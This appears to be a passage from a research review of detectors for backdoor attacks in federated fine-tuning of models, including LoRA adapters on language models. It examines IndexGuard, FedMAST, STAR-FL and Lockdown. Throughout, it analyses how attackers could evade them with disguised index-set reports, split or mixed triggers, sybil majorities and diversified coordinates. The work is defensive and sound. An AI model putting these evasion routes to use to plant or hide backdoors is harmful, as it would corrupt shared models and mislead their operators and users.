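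The same experiment offers some support for checking only the largest changes. On non-IID data without clipping, the attack succeeded 47.0% of the time when the server checked signs at the top 30% of coordinates, 77.9% at the top 50%, and 61.8% at the top 70%. If unimportant coordinates only added noise, the attack should have succeeded more often at 70% than at 50%, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

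Comparing the signs of the changes as well as the index sets could help the server distinguish a group of attackers from honest clients who change the same parts of the model. A client with mostly positive film reviews and one with mostly negative reviews might have similar index sets but change many of the same coordinates in opposite directions. Attackers who share a trigger and a target answer should mostly change their shared coordinates in the same direction.

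Sending signs would add one bit to each 22-bit position, making the Llama-3.2-3B message only about 5% longer. But signs would also reveal more about each client's data to the server. Dogani and colleagues avoid them because they carry information about the update's values.

It is also unclear how well AlignIns would work on adapters. Xu and colleagues tested it mainly on image models, with one text dataset, Sentiment140. The comparison with the global model would be almost useless in the first round of LoRA training, when A is random and B is zero, because a random direction carries no information about the task.

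In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to make honest clients easier to recognise by adding a term to each client's training objective that keeps its internal representations close to the global model's. Honest updates should then be more alike, leaving less natural variation for the server to mistake for an attack. The server also checks signs, using records from both the current round and earlier ones. Attackers can ignore the extra term, but this might make them stand out more.

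### Whether honest clients' masks overlap

FedCPA depends on honest clients having similar lists, so it would fail if skewed data made those lists very different. In *Sparsification Under Siege*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem at first to report such differences. They study federations in which clients save bandwidth by sending only the most important parts of their updates, along with a mask marking which parts these are. They write in the introduction that the masks of clients with non-IID data "barely overlap".

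Their own measurements contradict this. Later in the same paper, they report "a significant degree of overlap" between the masks. Each client keeps half of the model's weights, selected in groups called packs, and masks this large must overlap substantially. If ten clients each keep half of the packs, an average pack is in five masks, so ten of the 45 pairs of clients share it. On average, two clients therefore share at least 44% of the packs they each keep, however different their data are. The overlap is higher if clients keep some packs more often than others.

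An overlap between honest clients shows that they have something in common only if it is well above the level expected by chance, which depends on the share of the model that each client selects. For example, two clients that each chose half of the packs at random would have an expected overlap of 0.50.

| Method | Share selected | Overlap by chance | Model | Dirichlet parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
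| FedCPA | Top 1% and bottom 1% | 0.01 | ResNet-18 | 0.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | 50% | 0.50 | ResNet-20 | 1 |
| IndexGuard | 10%, according to the timings | 0.10 | Language models with adapters | 0.3 |

The same overlap can therefore be far above chance in one paper and below it in another. An overlap of 0.30 would be 30 times the chance level for FedCPA and three times for IndexGuard, but well below it for Jin and colleagues. In IndexGuard's published matrix, honest clients overlap at almost three times the chance level if K was a tenth of the coordinates. This is direct evidence that honest clients can share many positions, though it comes from only one run.

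Jin and colleagues also used less skewed data than the default tests of the other two methods do. A very low overlap would have been surprising with such data, and a high overlap doesn't show what happens when clients' data differ more. The results don't contradict those for FedCPA or IndexGuard, and the claim in the introduction is not good evidence against either method.

FedCPA and IndexGuard also measure importance differently, so evidence for FedCPA's lists may not apply to IndexGuard's. In the first round of LoRA training, every entry of B starts at zero, so its value afterwards equals its change. If an entry of B changes by 0.002, its FedCPA score is 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004. An entry of A that changes by only 0.001 but ends at 0.02 scores 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, which is five times as much. IndexGuard would rank the entry of B first because it changed more. The two methods could produce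 different lists from the same update, and honest clients' lists might be much more similar under one method than under the other.

Jin and colleagues also propose a defence, SafeSparse, in which the server looks for clients whose masks overlap unusually little with the others, and for clients whose updates have unusually similar signs. The first test is like FedCPA's and the second is closer to FoolsGold's. However, they tested SafeSparse only against untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse overall. A backdoor attacker also trains on the ordinary task, so its mask should look much more like an honest client's than an untargeted attacker's would.

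### Too little similarity and too much

Low similarity to the majority and high similarity within a minority can both be signs of an attack, but they may cancel out if a server combines them carelessly. For example, a server could score each client by its average overlap with all the others, which resembles part of FedCPA's score. Attackers with a shared trigger overlap less with honest clients, which lowers their average, but more with each other, which raises it.

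IndexGuard's published matrix can be used to estimate the size of this effect. The average overlap is 0.331 between two attackers, 0.285 between two honest clients, and 0.238 between an attacker and an honest client. The next table shows a client's average overlap with all other clients in a federation of 30, assuming these values stay the same as the number of attackers changes.

| Attackers | Average for an attacker | Average for an honest client |
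|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.254 | 0.275 |
| 9 | 0.264 | 0.270 |
| 12 | 0.273 | 0.266 |

A lone attacker is clearly less similar to the other clients than an honest client is. With nine attackers, as in the actual run, the difference almost disappears, and with 12, the attackers are more similar to the other clients than the honest clients are. Han and colleagues recognised this danger, so FedCPA also compares each client with the previous global model. When they left out that comparison, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 12.5% to 24.1%.

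IndexGuard avoids the problem by clustering clients first and then comparing the cohesion of the clusters, but it therefore misses a lone attacker. The server could also test each client's average overlap with only the largest cluster. In the published run, this overlap would average 0.238 for attackers and 0.285 for honest clients, and the difference wouldn't shrink with more attackers as long as the largest cluster remained honest.

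The extra test could catch a lone attacker, but it could also remove honest clients with unusual data. The least typical honest client in that run would score only about 0.03 above the average attacker. A hospital with more unusual data could easily score below the attackers, even though IndexGuard's current rule would never remove it for being different on its own.

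## Evidence from successive training rounds

IndexGuard's server evaluates each round separately, so it treats a client that looked slightly suspicious in ten consecutive rounds the same as one that did so once. A record of earlier rounds might reveal attackers whose overlap is too small to flag in any single round. It might also reveal a lone attacker, who has no partner to overlap with. Detectors that examine full updates already use such records, and their results show both benefits and drawbacks.

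### Comparisons within and across rounds

Let Sᵢ(t) be client i's index set in round t. IndexGuard compares different clients in the same round:

overlap(i, j, t) = |Sᵢ(t) ∩ Sⱼ(t)| / K

A server could also compare a client with its own past. If t′ is the last earlier round in which client i took part,

self-overlap(i, t) = |Sᵢ(t) ∩ Sᵢ(t′)| / K

Finally, a server could follow a group of clients C over R rounds and average the amount by which its cohesion exceeds that of the other clients:

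mean gap(C) = (1/R) × Σₜ [cohesion of C in round t − cohesion of the others in round t]

Suppose the five clients from the toy example train for a second round, and the two attackers switch to a new trigger.

| Client | Round 1 | Round 2 | Self-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attacker) | 3, 8, 19, 33 | 8, 14, 19, 25 | 0.50 |
| 2 (attacker) | 8, 19, 33, 40 | 8, 19, 25, 36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3, 12, 21, 27 | 3, 12, 21, 30 | 0.75 |
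| 4 | 3, 12, 30, 36 | 3, 12, 27, 36 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3, 21, 30, 40 | 3, 21, 27, 40 | 0.75 |

In both rounds, the attackers overlap by 0.75 and the honest clients by 0.50, so the attackers' mean gap is 0.25. The attackers' self-overlap is lower than the honest clients' because they changed the trigger. If they had kept it, their self-overlap might have been higher, so neither a low nor a high self-overlap proves an attack.

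Averaging over rounds helps when the gap is small. In the published overlap matrix, the attackers' cohesion exceeds the honest clients' by about 0.045, less than the 0.10 that the removal rule requires. Suppose chance made such gaps vary with a standard deviation of 0.03 per round. A gap of 0.045 would then be unremarkable in one round, but it would stand out in an average over nine independent rounds, which would have a standard deviation of 0.01. The server would have to choose the group in one round and measure it in later ones, because the most cohesive group in any round looks cohesive partly by chance.

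There are about 14 million ways to choose nine clients from 30, so if the same nine cluster together in two rounds, it is almost certainly not by chance. But they could still be honest clients with similar records.

### What the server could remember

Dogani and colleagues' method already has some of what is needed to use evidence from earlier rounds. It keeps the coordinate numbers and K fixed between rounds and lets clients smooth their changes before picking the K largest.

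However, an optional privacy measure prevents the server from calculating self-overlap. Clients can replace each position with a code computed from the position and a secret number called a salt. All clients use the same salt within a round, but the salt changes every round. Position 8 might become "f3a" for every client in round 1 and "09c" in round 2. The server can still count the codes that two clients share in a round, but it can't match codes from different rounds.

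The server still has the overlap matrix, because the codes preserve every overlap within a round. It can store the matrices and use them to calculate a group's mean gap, count how often two clients fall in the same cluster, or track each client's average overlap with the largest cluster. This average could partly replace self-overlap. Judging by the averages in the published matrix, it might drop by about 0.05 if an honest client turned malicious.

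If the server needs to calculate self-overlap itself, clients could keep the same salt for, say, ten rounds. But the server would then also see which codes each client keeps reporting, which is part of what the changing salt is meant to hide. Or each client could calculate its own self-overlap and report it, but an attacker could report a false number.

### Comparing a client with its own past

FLDetector (Zhang, Cao, Jia and Gong, 2022) is an early detector that uses clients' history. The server predicts each client's update from that client's past behaviour and flags clients whose actual updates don't match the prediction (Tabassum and Wu, 2026, *STAR-FL*). FLDetector therefore needs the values of the updates.

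In later tests, FLDetector did little better than a method that uses no information from earlier rounds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, ran it on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, a fifth of which poisoned their updates each round. Over six attacks and three levels of skew, the models' accuracy averaged 37.0% with FLDetector and 36.4% when the server took the median of each coordinate. These attacks aimed to lower accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The clients also used two different kinds of neural network, which FLDetector was not designed for, so the test is weak evidence of how it performs in an ordinary federation.

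Tabassum and Wu designed STAR-FL with occasional attackers in mind. The server keeps a moving average of each client's updates,

Rᵢ(t) = β · Rᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β) · Δᵢ(t)

and calculates the cosine similarity between this average and the current update Δᵢ(t). Honest clients should be consistent and score high. The server groups the clients by score and treats the smaller group as suspicious.

The average includes the update being tested, which makes every client look more consistent than it is. With β = 0.5, an update orthogonal to a past average of the same length would score 0.71 instead of 0.

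STAR-FL adds two other defences. One clusters the clients' last-layer updates within the round and flags the cluster whose members are more alike, much as IndexGuard does. The other reverses the average change at every coordinate where the clients' signs don't clearly agree. The paper leaves unclear how the server combines the clustering with the history test. Its overview describes removing clients that both tests flag, but its pseudocode keeps only clients that neither test flags, which would exclude many more.

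The main tests of STAR-FL had 20 clients, half of which took part in each round, and the attackers poisoned their data every third round. When 30% of clients were attackers and the data was IID, STAR-FL cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3.6% on Fashion-MNIST and from 77.5% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 5.5 on CIFAR-10.

Tabassum and Wu also ran the parts separately, with 10% attackers. The table shows the attack success rate.

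| Defence | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between clients | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Comparison with the client's own past | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Both comparisons | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Sign rule alone | 1.3% | 4.7% |

The history test alone did about as well as the comparison between clients on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. But the sign rule, which uses no history, did as well as either. The experiments include no undefended run with 10% attackers, so the attack may have been weak even without a defence. On CIFAR-10, the attack counts as successful when the model mistakes a dog for a horse, which even a clean model sometimes does, so a success rate of a few per cent may be ordinary error.

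Skewed data weakened STAR-FL considerably. On Fashion-MNIST, with attackers making up 30% of clients, the attack success rate rose to 9.1% at a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 and 20.1% at 0.5. IndexGuard's default of 0.3 makes the data even more skewed.

### Slow drift over many appearances

An attacker can make each update look normal and rely on small, repeated pushes. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, developed FedMAST to detect such pushes by their accumulated direction. The method combines several scores, one of which tracks the singular values of a client's updates. In each round, the server standardises two quantities against the other clients: the share of the total that the largest singular value holds, and the entropy. It then calculates

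s = −(standardised share) + (standardised entropy)

drift after this appearance = 0.7 × previous drift + 0.3 × s

A client accumulates a positive drift if its changes are always spread more evenly than other clients'. Suppose an attacker scores s = +1 every time, while an honest client alternates between +1 and −1. After five appearances, the attacker's drift is 1 and the honest client's is 0.37. If the scores had no signs, both would have a drift of 1.

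Once a client has appeared at least five times, the server flags it if its drift exceeds both 0.5 and the 85th percentile among eligible clients. If honest clients often drift beyond 0.5, this rule can flag up to 15% of them even when nobody attacks.

Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with a small image model, 100 clients and 200 rounds. The server sampled ten clients per round and started with records from 50 attack-free rounds. The six attacks tested had success rates between 0.9% and 2.6% over the last 100 rounds. One of them, LGA, aligns malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer. It succeeded every time against AlignIns, which analyzes each round separately. The next table shows FedMAST's results against LGA with parts of the method changed.

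| Version | Attack success | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2% | 99.7% | 23.0% |
| No drift score | 24.1% | 29.6% | 25.0% |
| Drift judged each round, without signs | 22.7% | 34.6% | 28.5% |
| No history component | 5.7% | 67.5% | 18.2% |

This is the clearest evidence that using data from earlier rounds can expose malicious updates that a single round would miss. However, the third version removes both the signs and the accumulation, so it is unclear which matters more. The benefit also depends on the attack. For LGA, the drift score alone flagged 89% of malicious updates, and no other score flagged more than 1.8%. For another attack, 3DFed, the drift score flagged none of the malicious updates, while the other scores flagged all of them.

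The tradeoff is a high rate of false alarms, which fall repeatedly on the same clients. FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack. Over the six experiments, five clients' datasets accounted for 6.5% of honest appearances but a third of the wrongful rejections, and the server rejected their updates 69% of the time. In a run with more skewed data, Subramanian and colleagues found that the five worst-affected clients did not have unusual mixes of classes. An operator might therefore be unable to predict from class counts which clients the detector will reject most often.

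FedMAST protects its records from attackers by not updating them after a suspicious round. It can also start without any records. In one such test, with attackers active from the beginning, it accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds and rejected all 98 later ones. That test used a cruder attack than LGA.

The method needs the values of each update, so it can't run under secure aggregation. It also needs stable client identifiers, and Subramanian and colleagues have not tested attackers who return under new ones. Storing IndexGuard's overlap matrices across rounds would have the same problem, because a client with a new identifier has no recorded history.

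### How steady the two LoRA matrices are

Self-overlap is informative only if an honest client changes similar coordinates from round to round. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tracked the A and B matrices of clients' adapters over 200 rounds. They measured the five largest singular values as a share of the sum of all singular values. In their example, this share stayed above 90% for A but fluctuated widely for B in both honest and poisoned clients. Their detector, Horus, therefore uses only A, which gave better accuracy under attack than using B or both.

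The result suggests a possible problem for index sets, because a client's largest changes may well be in B. If B is as volatile in language models, honest clients might have low self-overlap, which would make a sudden change hard to notice. The server could check this by using separate index sets for A and B.

However, the measurement is only loosely related to which coordinates change most. In any rank-8 matrix, the five largest of the eight singular values hold at least 62.5% of the total, so 90% is weaker evidence than it seems. Rotating a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so those of A could stay stable while its most-changed entries differ each round. The experiments used small image models and attacks meant to lower accuracy, and the plot comparing A and B shows only one honest client and two poisoned ones.

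### How long a backdoor lasts

A detector that relies on evidence from several rounds can't act immediately, and the backdoor becomes more effective in the meantime. Dogani and colleagues ran a federation of ten clients in which three attackers shared the inserted-sentence trigger and poisoned 10% of their data. The attack success rate was 17% after the first round, 83% by the fifth and nearly 99% by the ninth. A test that waits for five appearances, as FedMAST's drift score does, would start when the backdoor already worked most of the time.

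Excluding the attackers at that point might not remove the backdoor. Vuillod and colleagues studied this with the vision model described earlier. They removed the attackers after 30 rounds in their main tests and after 200 in others, and continued training until round 1,500. They define the x% lifespan as the last round in which the attack success rate is above x%. If the rate falls below 50% in round 400 but briefly rises above 50% one last time in round 620, the 50% lifespan is 620.

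In a comparison of LoRA ranks 2, 8 and 32, a fully established backdoor lasted longer at lower ranks. This is unwelcome because small adapters are popular for their low resource use, and it makes early detection more valuable. The length of the attack strongly influenced the results, however, so a lifespan measured in one experiment doesn't carry over to another. In the language-model runs by Dogani and colleagues, the attackers never leave, so those runs don't show how long the backdoor would survive without them.

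### What can mislead a test based on history

When the server samples only a few clients per round, records accumulate slowly. With 10 of 100 clients per round, as in the experiments on FedMAST, a client takes part in about 20 of 200 rounds, but any two clients are sampled together in only about two. The server can therefore learn much more about individual clients than about pairs. Sampling also weakens the comparison within a round. If five of the 100 clients are attackers, as in the lifespan experiments, two or more of them appear together in only 8% of rounds, so IndexGuard has no pair of attackers to find in the other 92%.

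An honest client's self-overlap can drop because its data changed, for example when a hospital opens a new ward. If several hospitals adopt the same record template in the same month, their self-overlap falls while their overlap with one another rises, which is the same pattern a group of attackers would produce when they had just started to poison.

Early in training, a client's updates mostly share a direction that improves performance on its task. As the model converges, this shared component shrinks and random variation makes up more of each update. If the shared component is twice as large as the noise, two updates from the same client have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If it is half as large, they have a similarity of about 0.2. A fixed threshold set in the early rounds would therefore eventually flag every client. STAR-FL and FedMAST reduce this problem by comparing each client's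 score with other clients' scores in the same round.

Comparing a client with its own past rounds may miss an attacker who poisons every round, because that attacker behaves consistently. An attacker who poisons every third round is inconsistent, but averaging over rounds weakens the evidence. If a group's cohesion gap is 0.12 in attack rounds and zero otherwise, its mean gap is only 0.04. Counting the rounds with a large gap would preserve more of the signal, but honest groups would also sometimes exceed the threshold.

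Smoothing can hide occasional attacks too. Suppose a coordinate changes by 0.050 in every third round and by 0.005 in the others, and the smallest change on the client's list is 0.030. Without smoothing, the coordinate appears on the list whenever the client attacks. A moving average with 90% of its weight on the past stays between about 0.018 and 0.022, so the coordinate never appears on the list.

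None of the studies discussed here tested index sets over successive rounds on language-model adapters. Dogani and colleagues write that attackers often stand out from early rounds, but they don't report detection results by round. They could test this with little extra work by saving the overlap matrix from every round of their existing experiments, which is 435 numbers per round for 30 clients.

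## Tests with attackers who adapt

In the experiments described so far, attackers didn't try to avoid detection, but a real attacker may know how the detector works. Fenaux and colleagues tested defences that read full updates against attackers with worst-case knowledge, including the server's aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round. These attackers defeated 13 existing defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20, and in some cases with only one. IndexGuard wasn't among the 13, and few real attackers would know every honest update, but the result is a good reason not to rely on tests with naive attackers.

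IndexGuard needs clients to report their index sets truthfully. It also works best when the attackers share a trigger, are a minority, and make their largest changes at the same coordinates. Dogani and colleagues tested false reports and mixed triggers. They did not test attackers who are not a minority or who make their largest changes at different coordinates, so the evidence on those cases comes from the removal rule itself and from experiments on another defence.

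### False reports

In the first test, each attacker trained a poisoned adapter but sent the server a false index set. The false set mixed positions from the poisoned update with positions from a harmless-looking one. Where the two updates' positions differed, a fraction b came from the poisoned update, so a smaller b made the false set look more harmless. The second column gives the attack success rate after ten rounds without filtering.

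| b | Attack success without the detector | Detection accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 71.2% | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 58.3% | 75.8% | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 62.6% | 77.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 66.5% | 96.7% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 100.0% | 1.00 |

At b = 0.1, the AUC is barely better than guessing. By default, six of the 30 clients in these experiments are attackers, so a server that labels every client benign is 80% accurate. The detector's accuracy at b = 0.1 is only 71.2%, and in each of the first three rows the server would have been more accurate if it had removed nobody. At b = 0.1 it misclassified 8.6 clients per round. At most six of those could be missed attackers, so it must also have excluded at least 2.6 honest clients per round.

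However, Dogani and colleagues don't state how many attackers this test had, and the row for b = 0.4 fits nine attackers among 30 clients better. If they calculated the AUC from the server's verdicts alone, it would be the average of the share of attackers that the server caught and the share of honest clients that it kept. Missing one of nine attackers and making no other mistake would then give the server an accuracy of 29/30, or 96.7%, and an AUC of (8/9 + 1)/2, or 0.94, both of which match the table.

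The detector was close to useless against the best-disguised reports, at b = 0.1. Its accuracy there was 71.2%, while labelling everyone benign would be 70% accurate with nine attackers. The figures in that row imply that the server caught about 15% of the attackers and wrongly excluded 4% or 5% of the honest clients.

Accuracy drops by 19 points between b = 0.4 and b = 0.3. The table has no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell how sharp the drop is. The paper also does not identify the model or the trigger used in this test. But the attacker chooses b, so an operator should plan for the top row of the table.

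### Whether the disguise weakens the attack

Dogani and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between avoiding detection and planting a strong backdoor. The table seems to support this, since attack success rises from 55.1% to 82.4% as the disguise gets worse.

Without the detector, a false report can't change the model, because the attacker writes it after training and the server ignores it. The same poisoned updates would enter the average whatever the attackers claimed, so all five rows should show the same attack success, apart from chance. The paper doesn't explain the 27-point difference.

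Perhaps b also changed the attackers' updates, for instance because they left out some of the poisoned changes that would have exposed them. That would explain why the table shows a weaker backdoor when the disguise is better. But then the test was at least partly about attackers who disguise their updates, and forcing them to report truthfully wouldn't stop them.

The poisoning may also have differed between rows for some other reason, or each row may come from too few runs. If b changed only the report, there is no trade-off, and an attacker could combine the disguise of the first row with the 82.4% success of the last. Repeating the test with identical updates in every row would settle the question.

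Even if the trade-off is real, it would offer little protection, because a backdoor that works 55.1% of the time is dangerous. The backdoor might also work more often after more training rounds, as it did in the longer runs that Dogani and colleagues report elsewhere.

The table also doesn't give attack success with the detector switched on, the figure operators most need. At b = 0.1, filtering could even make matters worse. If there were six attackers and the server missed them all but excluded 2.6 honest clients, the attackers' share of the remaining clients would rise from 20% to 22%.

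### Proving that a report is correct

The server detects false reports by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the client show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The client first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its update without disclosing it. It then sends its index set with a proof that these positions hold the K largest changes in the committed update. The server rejects the report if the proof is invalid.

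A proof of this kind has to cover every coordinate, including those the client did not list. For example, it can show that every listed change is at least as large as a single cut-off and every unlisted change is no larger than it.

Dogani and colleagues built a prototype with Groth16, a proof system whose proofs are short and quick to check. For an update with only 32 private numbers, the one-time setup took 7.1 seconds, a client took 4.02 seconds to produce a proof, and the server took 0.86 seconds to verify it.

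The Llama-3.2-3B adapter has 2,293,760 monitored coordinates, 71,680 times as many as the prototype. The prototype translates the check into about 7,000 equations, or 220 per number. At the same ratio, the Llama adapter would need about 500 million. If proving time grew in proportion, each client would need about 80 hours per round, compared with 13.5 minutes for local training. This estimate is probably too high, because part of the prototype's four-second proving time is likely a fixed start-up cost. Still, proving would have to be over 350 times faster than estimated to match the training time. The prototype shows that the idea works in principle, but not that clients could use it on a real adapter.

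The scheme has another problem besides speed. The proof connects the index set to the committed update, but the scheme as described doesn't connect that update to the one the client later masks for secure aggregation. A dishonest client could prove a true statement about a harmless update and contribute a different one. To prevent this, the client would also have to prove that its masked vector equals the committed update plus the agreed masks, which adds work for every coordinate.

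The formal scheme also conflicts with hashing the positions for privacy. In the proof, each client hashes its positions with its own secret random numbers, so the same position would have a different hash for every client and the server couldn't count matches. The prototype avoids this by leaving the positions visible.

Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that no such proof can show that the training data were clean. A client that trained on poisoned examples can still produce a valid proof. A complete proof would force attackers to report as truthfully as they did in the main experiments, where detection worked well. The server could then catch them only if their true index sets still revealed the attack.

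### Attackers with different triggers

If each attacker plants a different trigger, the attackers may not share a group of coordinates. Dogani and colleagues argue that such attacks are also weaker, so they treat a shared trigger as the main threat.

Their evidence is a comparison with the ten-client run described earlier, in which three attackers shared the inserted-sentence trigger and reached nearly 99% attack success by the ninth round. When each attacker used a different trigger (the inserted sentence, the rare word or the sentence structure), the average success rate over the three triggers was only 33.4% by the tenth round.

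The mixed attack was slower, but these runs don't show why, or whether it would have stayed weak. It could be slower because only one client trained each trigger, whereas in the first run three clients trained the same one. The rare word and the sentence structure may also be harder to plant than the inserted sentence, but no run tested either of them with all three attackers sharing it. The comparison also stops after about ten rounds. In the earlier experiment with two attackers and lighter poisoning, training ran for about thirty rounds, and the backdoor eventually worked almost every time.

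An average over triggers can also be misleading. If one of the three triggers always worked and the other two never did, the average would be 33.3%, almost exactly the reported figure. An attacker who needs only one working trigger would then succeed every time.

**Splitting one trigger.** Research on image models gives a better idea of whether dividing the work among attackers weakens a backdoor in general. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. Earlier studies reported that this was stronger than having one attacker use the complete trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that those comparisons changed the number of attackers as well as the trigger. They separated the two effects by comparing three set-ups:

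- one attacker with the complete trigger
- four attackers with the complete trigger
- four attackers with one piece each

The experiments used 100 clients, with the server sampling ten per round, and repeated each comparison with five random seeds. They also included a version with 14 attackers. Adding attackers raised attack success in every seed of every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally.

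Whether splitting the trigger helped the attackers depended partly on how far apart the pieces were. For one image model on CIFAR-10, 100 rounds after the attackers left, the split trigger's success rate was 9.6 points lower than the complete trigger's when the pieces were close together, but 16.6 points higher when they were far apart.

The results also depended on tuning. On small image models, the split trigger at first trailed the complete trigger by up to 56.1 points because Lian and colleagues had chosen the amount of local training to suit the complete trigger. With more local training, the split trigger matched or slightly outperformed the complete one. The mixed-trigger attack on the language model might also have looked stronger with separate tuning.

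These results don't support the idea that divided attackers are generally weak. They also don't refute Dogani and colleagues' finding, because pieces of one trigger can reinforce each other when they appear together, while three unrelated triggers may not. All the experiments used image patches as triggers, and Lian and colleagues list textual triggers as an open problem.

Models trained on pieces of a trigger responded to their most effective single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the whole trigger. For models trained on the whole trigger, the median was 19%. Testing only the whole trigger would therefore miss several smaller triggers that also work, which is another reason to report each trigger separately.

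Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed* why attack results from different papers are hard to compare. Researchers use different numbers of attackers, and some include every attacker in each round while others sample clients at random. Papers also differ in whether the attackers all train on the same dataset, which Dao and colleagues found has a large effect on some attacks. This could matter for IndexGuard, because attackers who train on the same examples should have more similar index sets even if their triggers differ.

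### Detection of mixed triggers and the affinity rule

Slow attacks can still be dangerous if the server doesn't remove the attackers. Dogani and colleagues report these results for mixed triggers, using an extended version of their removal rule. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Triggers | Accuracy | AUC | Attackers missed, if nine of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence and sentence structure | 100% | 1.000 | 0 |
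| Inserted sentence and rare word | 96.67% | 0.944 | 1 |
| All three | 93.30% | 0.888 | 2 |
| Rare word and sentence structure | 90.00% | 0.833 | 3 |

The paper doesn't give the number of attackers here either, but every row is consistent with nine attackers among 30 clients if the AUC again comes from the server's verdicts. Three rounds of ten clients with three attackers each would give the same totals. All the server's mistakes would then be missed attackers. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but an accuracy of 90% would mean that the server missed a third of the attackers.

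The extended rule adds a test of affinity, which is the average overlap between the members of a cluster and the members of the largest cluster. Under the basic rule, the server removes small clusters that are unusually cohesive. Under the extended one, it also removes a small cluster if

affinity(C) ≤ median affinity of the clusters other than the largest − a margin

Attackers with different triggers might not resemble each other, but they should all differ from the honest majority, as the attackers did in the published overlap matrix.

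The test can't flag anything when there are only two clusters, because the smaller cluster's affinity is then the median and can't fall below it by the required margin. Dogani and colleagues therefore use more clusters for mixed triggers, but they don't specify the number of clusters or the size of the margin.

When there are more clusters, the test compares the small clusters with one another, so several groups of attackers can hide each other. The following example is invented and uses a margin of 0.02.

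| Cluster | Clients | Affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest majority | 21 | – |
| Attackers with one trigger | 4 | 0.24 |
| Attackers with another trigger | 4 | 0.23 |
| An honest client with unusual data | 1 | 0.20 |

The median affinity is 0.23, so the threshold is 0.21. Neither group of attackers has an affinity below it. The unusual honest client does, but both tests exempt clusters with one member. The server flags nobody unless one of the attackers' groups is cohesive enough to fail the basic test.

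No cluster then looks suspicious, so the server falls back on removing the one with the lowest affinity. In the example, it would exclude the honest client and keep all eight attackers.

The fallback ignores the minimum of two members and the limit on a cluster's size. It can therefore catch a lone attacker, whom the basic rule always misses. But it also removes at least one client in every round, even if every client is honest. If 30 honest clients fell into clusters of 16 and 14, it would remove 14 of them.

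Dogani and colleagues use the extended rule only in the mixed-trigger test, but the operator of a real server doesn't know which kind of attack is under way, if any. The paper doesn't report how many attackers the basic rule catches in that test, or how many honest clients the extended rule removes when nobody attacks. An operator would need both numbers to choose between the rules.

It is also unclear whether mixed triggers help attackers evade other detectors. When Lian and colleagues tested three filters that use full updates, the split trigger did no better than the complete one. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 3.0% to 8.8% for the split trigger and 9.4% to 27.7% for the complete one. But unlike IndexGuard, none of those filters detects attackers by their similarity to each other, so IndexGuard's performance could suffer more when attackers have less in common.

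### When attackers are not a small minority

The server treats the largest cluster as honest, so it can't detect attackers who form that cluster. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that the method would need outside information if most clients were malicious.

Fenaux and colleagues describe an honest majority as a common assumption in this field. The assumption is reasonable for a few hospitals that know each other, but much less safe in an open federation, where one person may be able to register many clients. Extra attackers also make a backdoor considerably stronger, as the results on distributed triggers show.

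IndexGuard also stops protecting the model before attackers make up half of the clients. With two clusters, the size limit prevents the server from removing 13 attackers among 30 clients (43%).

With more clusters, an even smaller share may be enough. Suppose 12 of 30 clients are attackers with a shared trigger, and the 18 honest clients form groups of ten and eight because their data differ. The attackers are then the largest cluster, with 40% of the clients. The server would protect them and measure the other clients' affinity to them. If it flagged no clients, the fallback would remove one of the two honest groups.

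Random sampling can create the same problem in single rounds. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers and the server samples ten per round. With two clusters, the server can remove at most four attackers, because four is below the limit of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, but five is above the limit of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Five or more attackers would be sampled in about 2.5% of rounds, or roughly five out of 200. These rounds would occur even if the clustering never made a mistake, though so few may not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor.

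### Attackers who change different coordinates

Attackers could also share a trigger and report truthfully but make their largest changes at different coordinates. LoRA does not rule this out, because different entries of A and B can produce the same change to the model. Some attacks on whole models already avoid commonly updated coordinates, although attackers who all choose the same rarely updated coordinates may make their updates more alike. Dogani and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately diversify their index sets to future work.

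The most closely related experiments are on Lockdown, a defense in which the server treats clients' masks as votes on which parameters to keep. Its developers tested it against two attacks designed to defeat it.

In the first, the attackers refused to adapt their masks to their own data. Lockdown withstood this attack, even though it depends on the masks of attackers and honest clients growing apart. When the developers stopped all clients from adapting their masks, an ordinary backdoor succeeded 49.4% of the time on IID data and 85.3% on non-IID data, compared with 7.1% and 3.4% under the normal procedure. Lockdown seems to work as long as the honest clients keep adapting their masks.

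In the second test, the attackers knew which parameters would survive the vote, and their backdoor got through. The developers consider this knowledge very hard to obtain, because the server sends each client only the parameters in that client's own mask, but they don't claim that Lockdown can withstand every attack tailored to it. The best threshold for the vote depends on the number of attackers, which the server usually doesn't know, so the developers suggest half the clients as a general setting.

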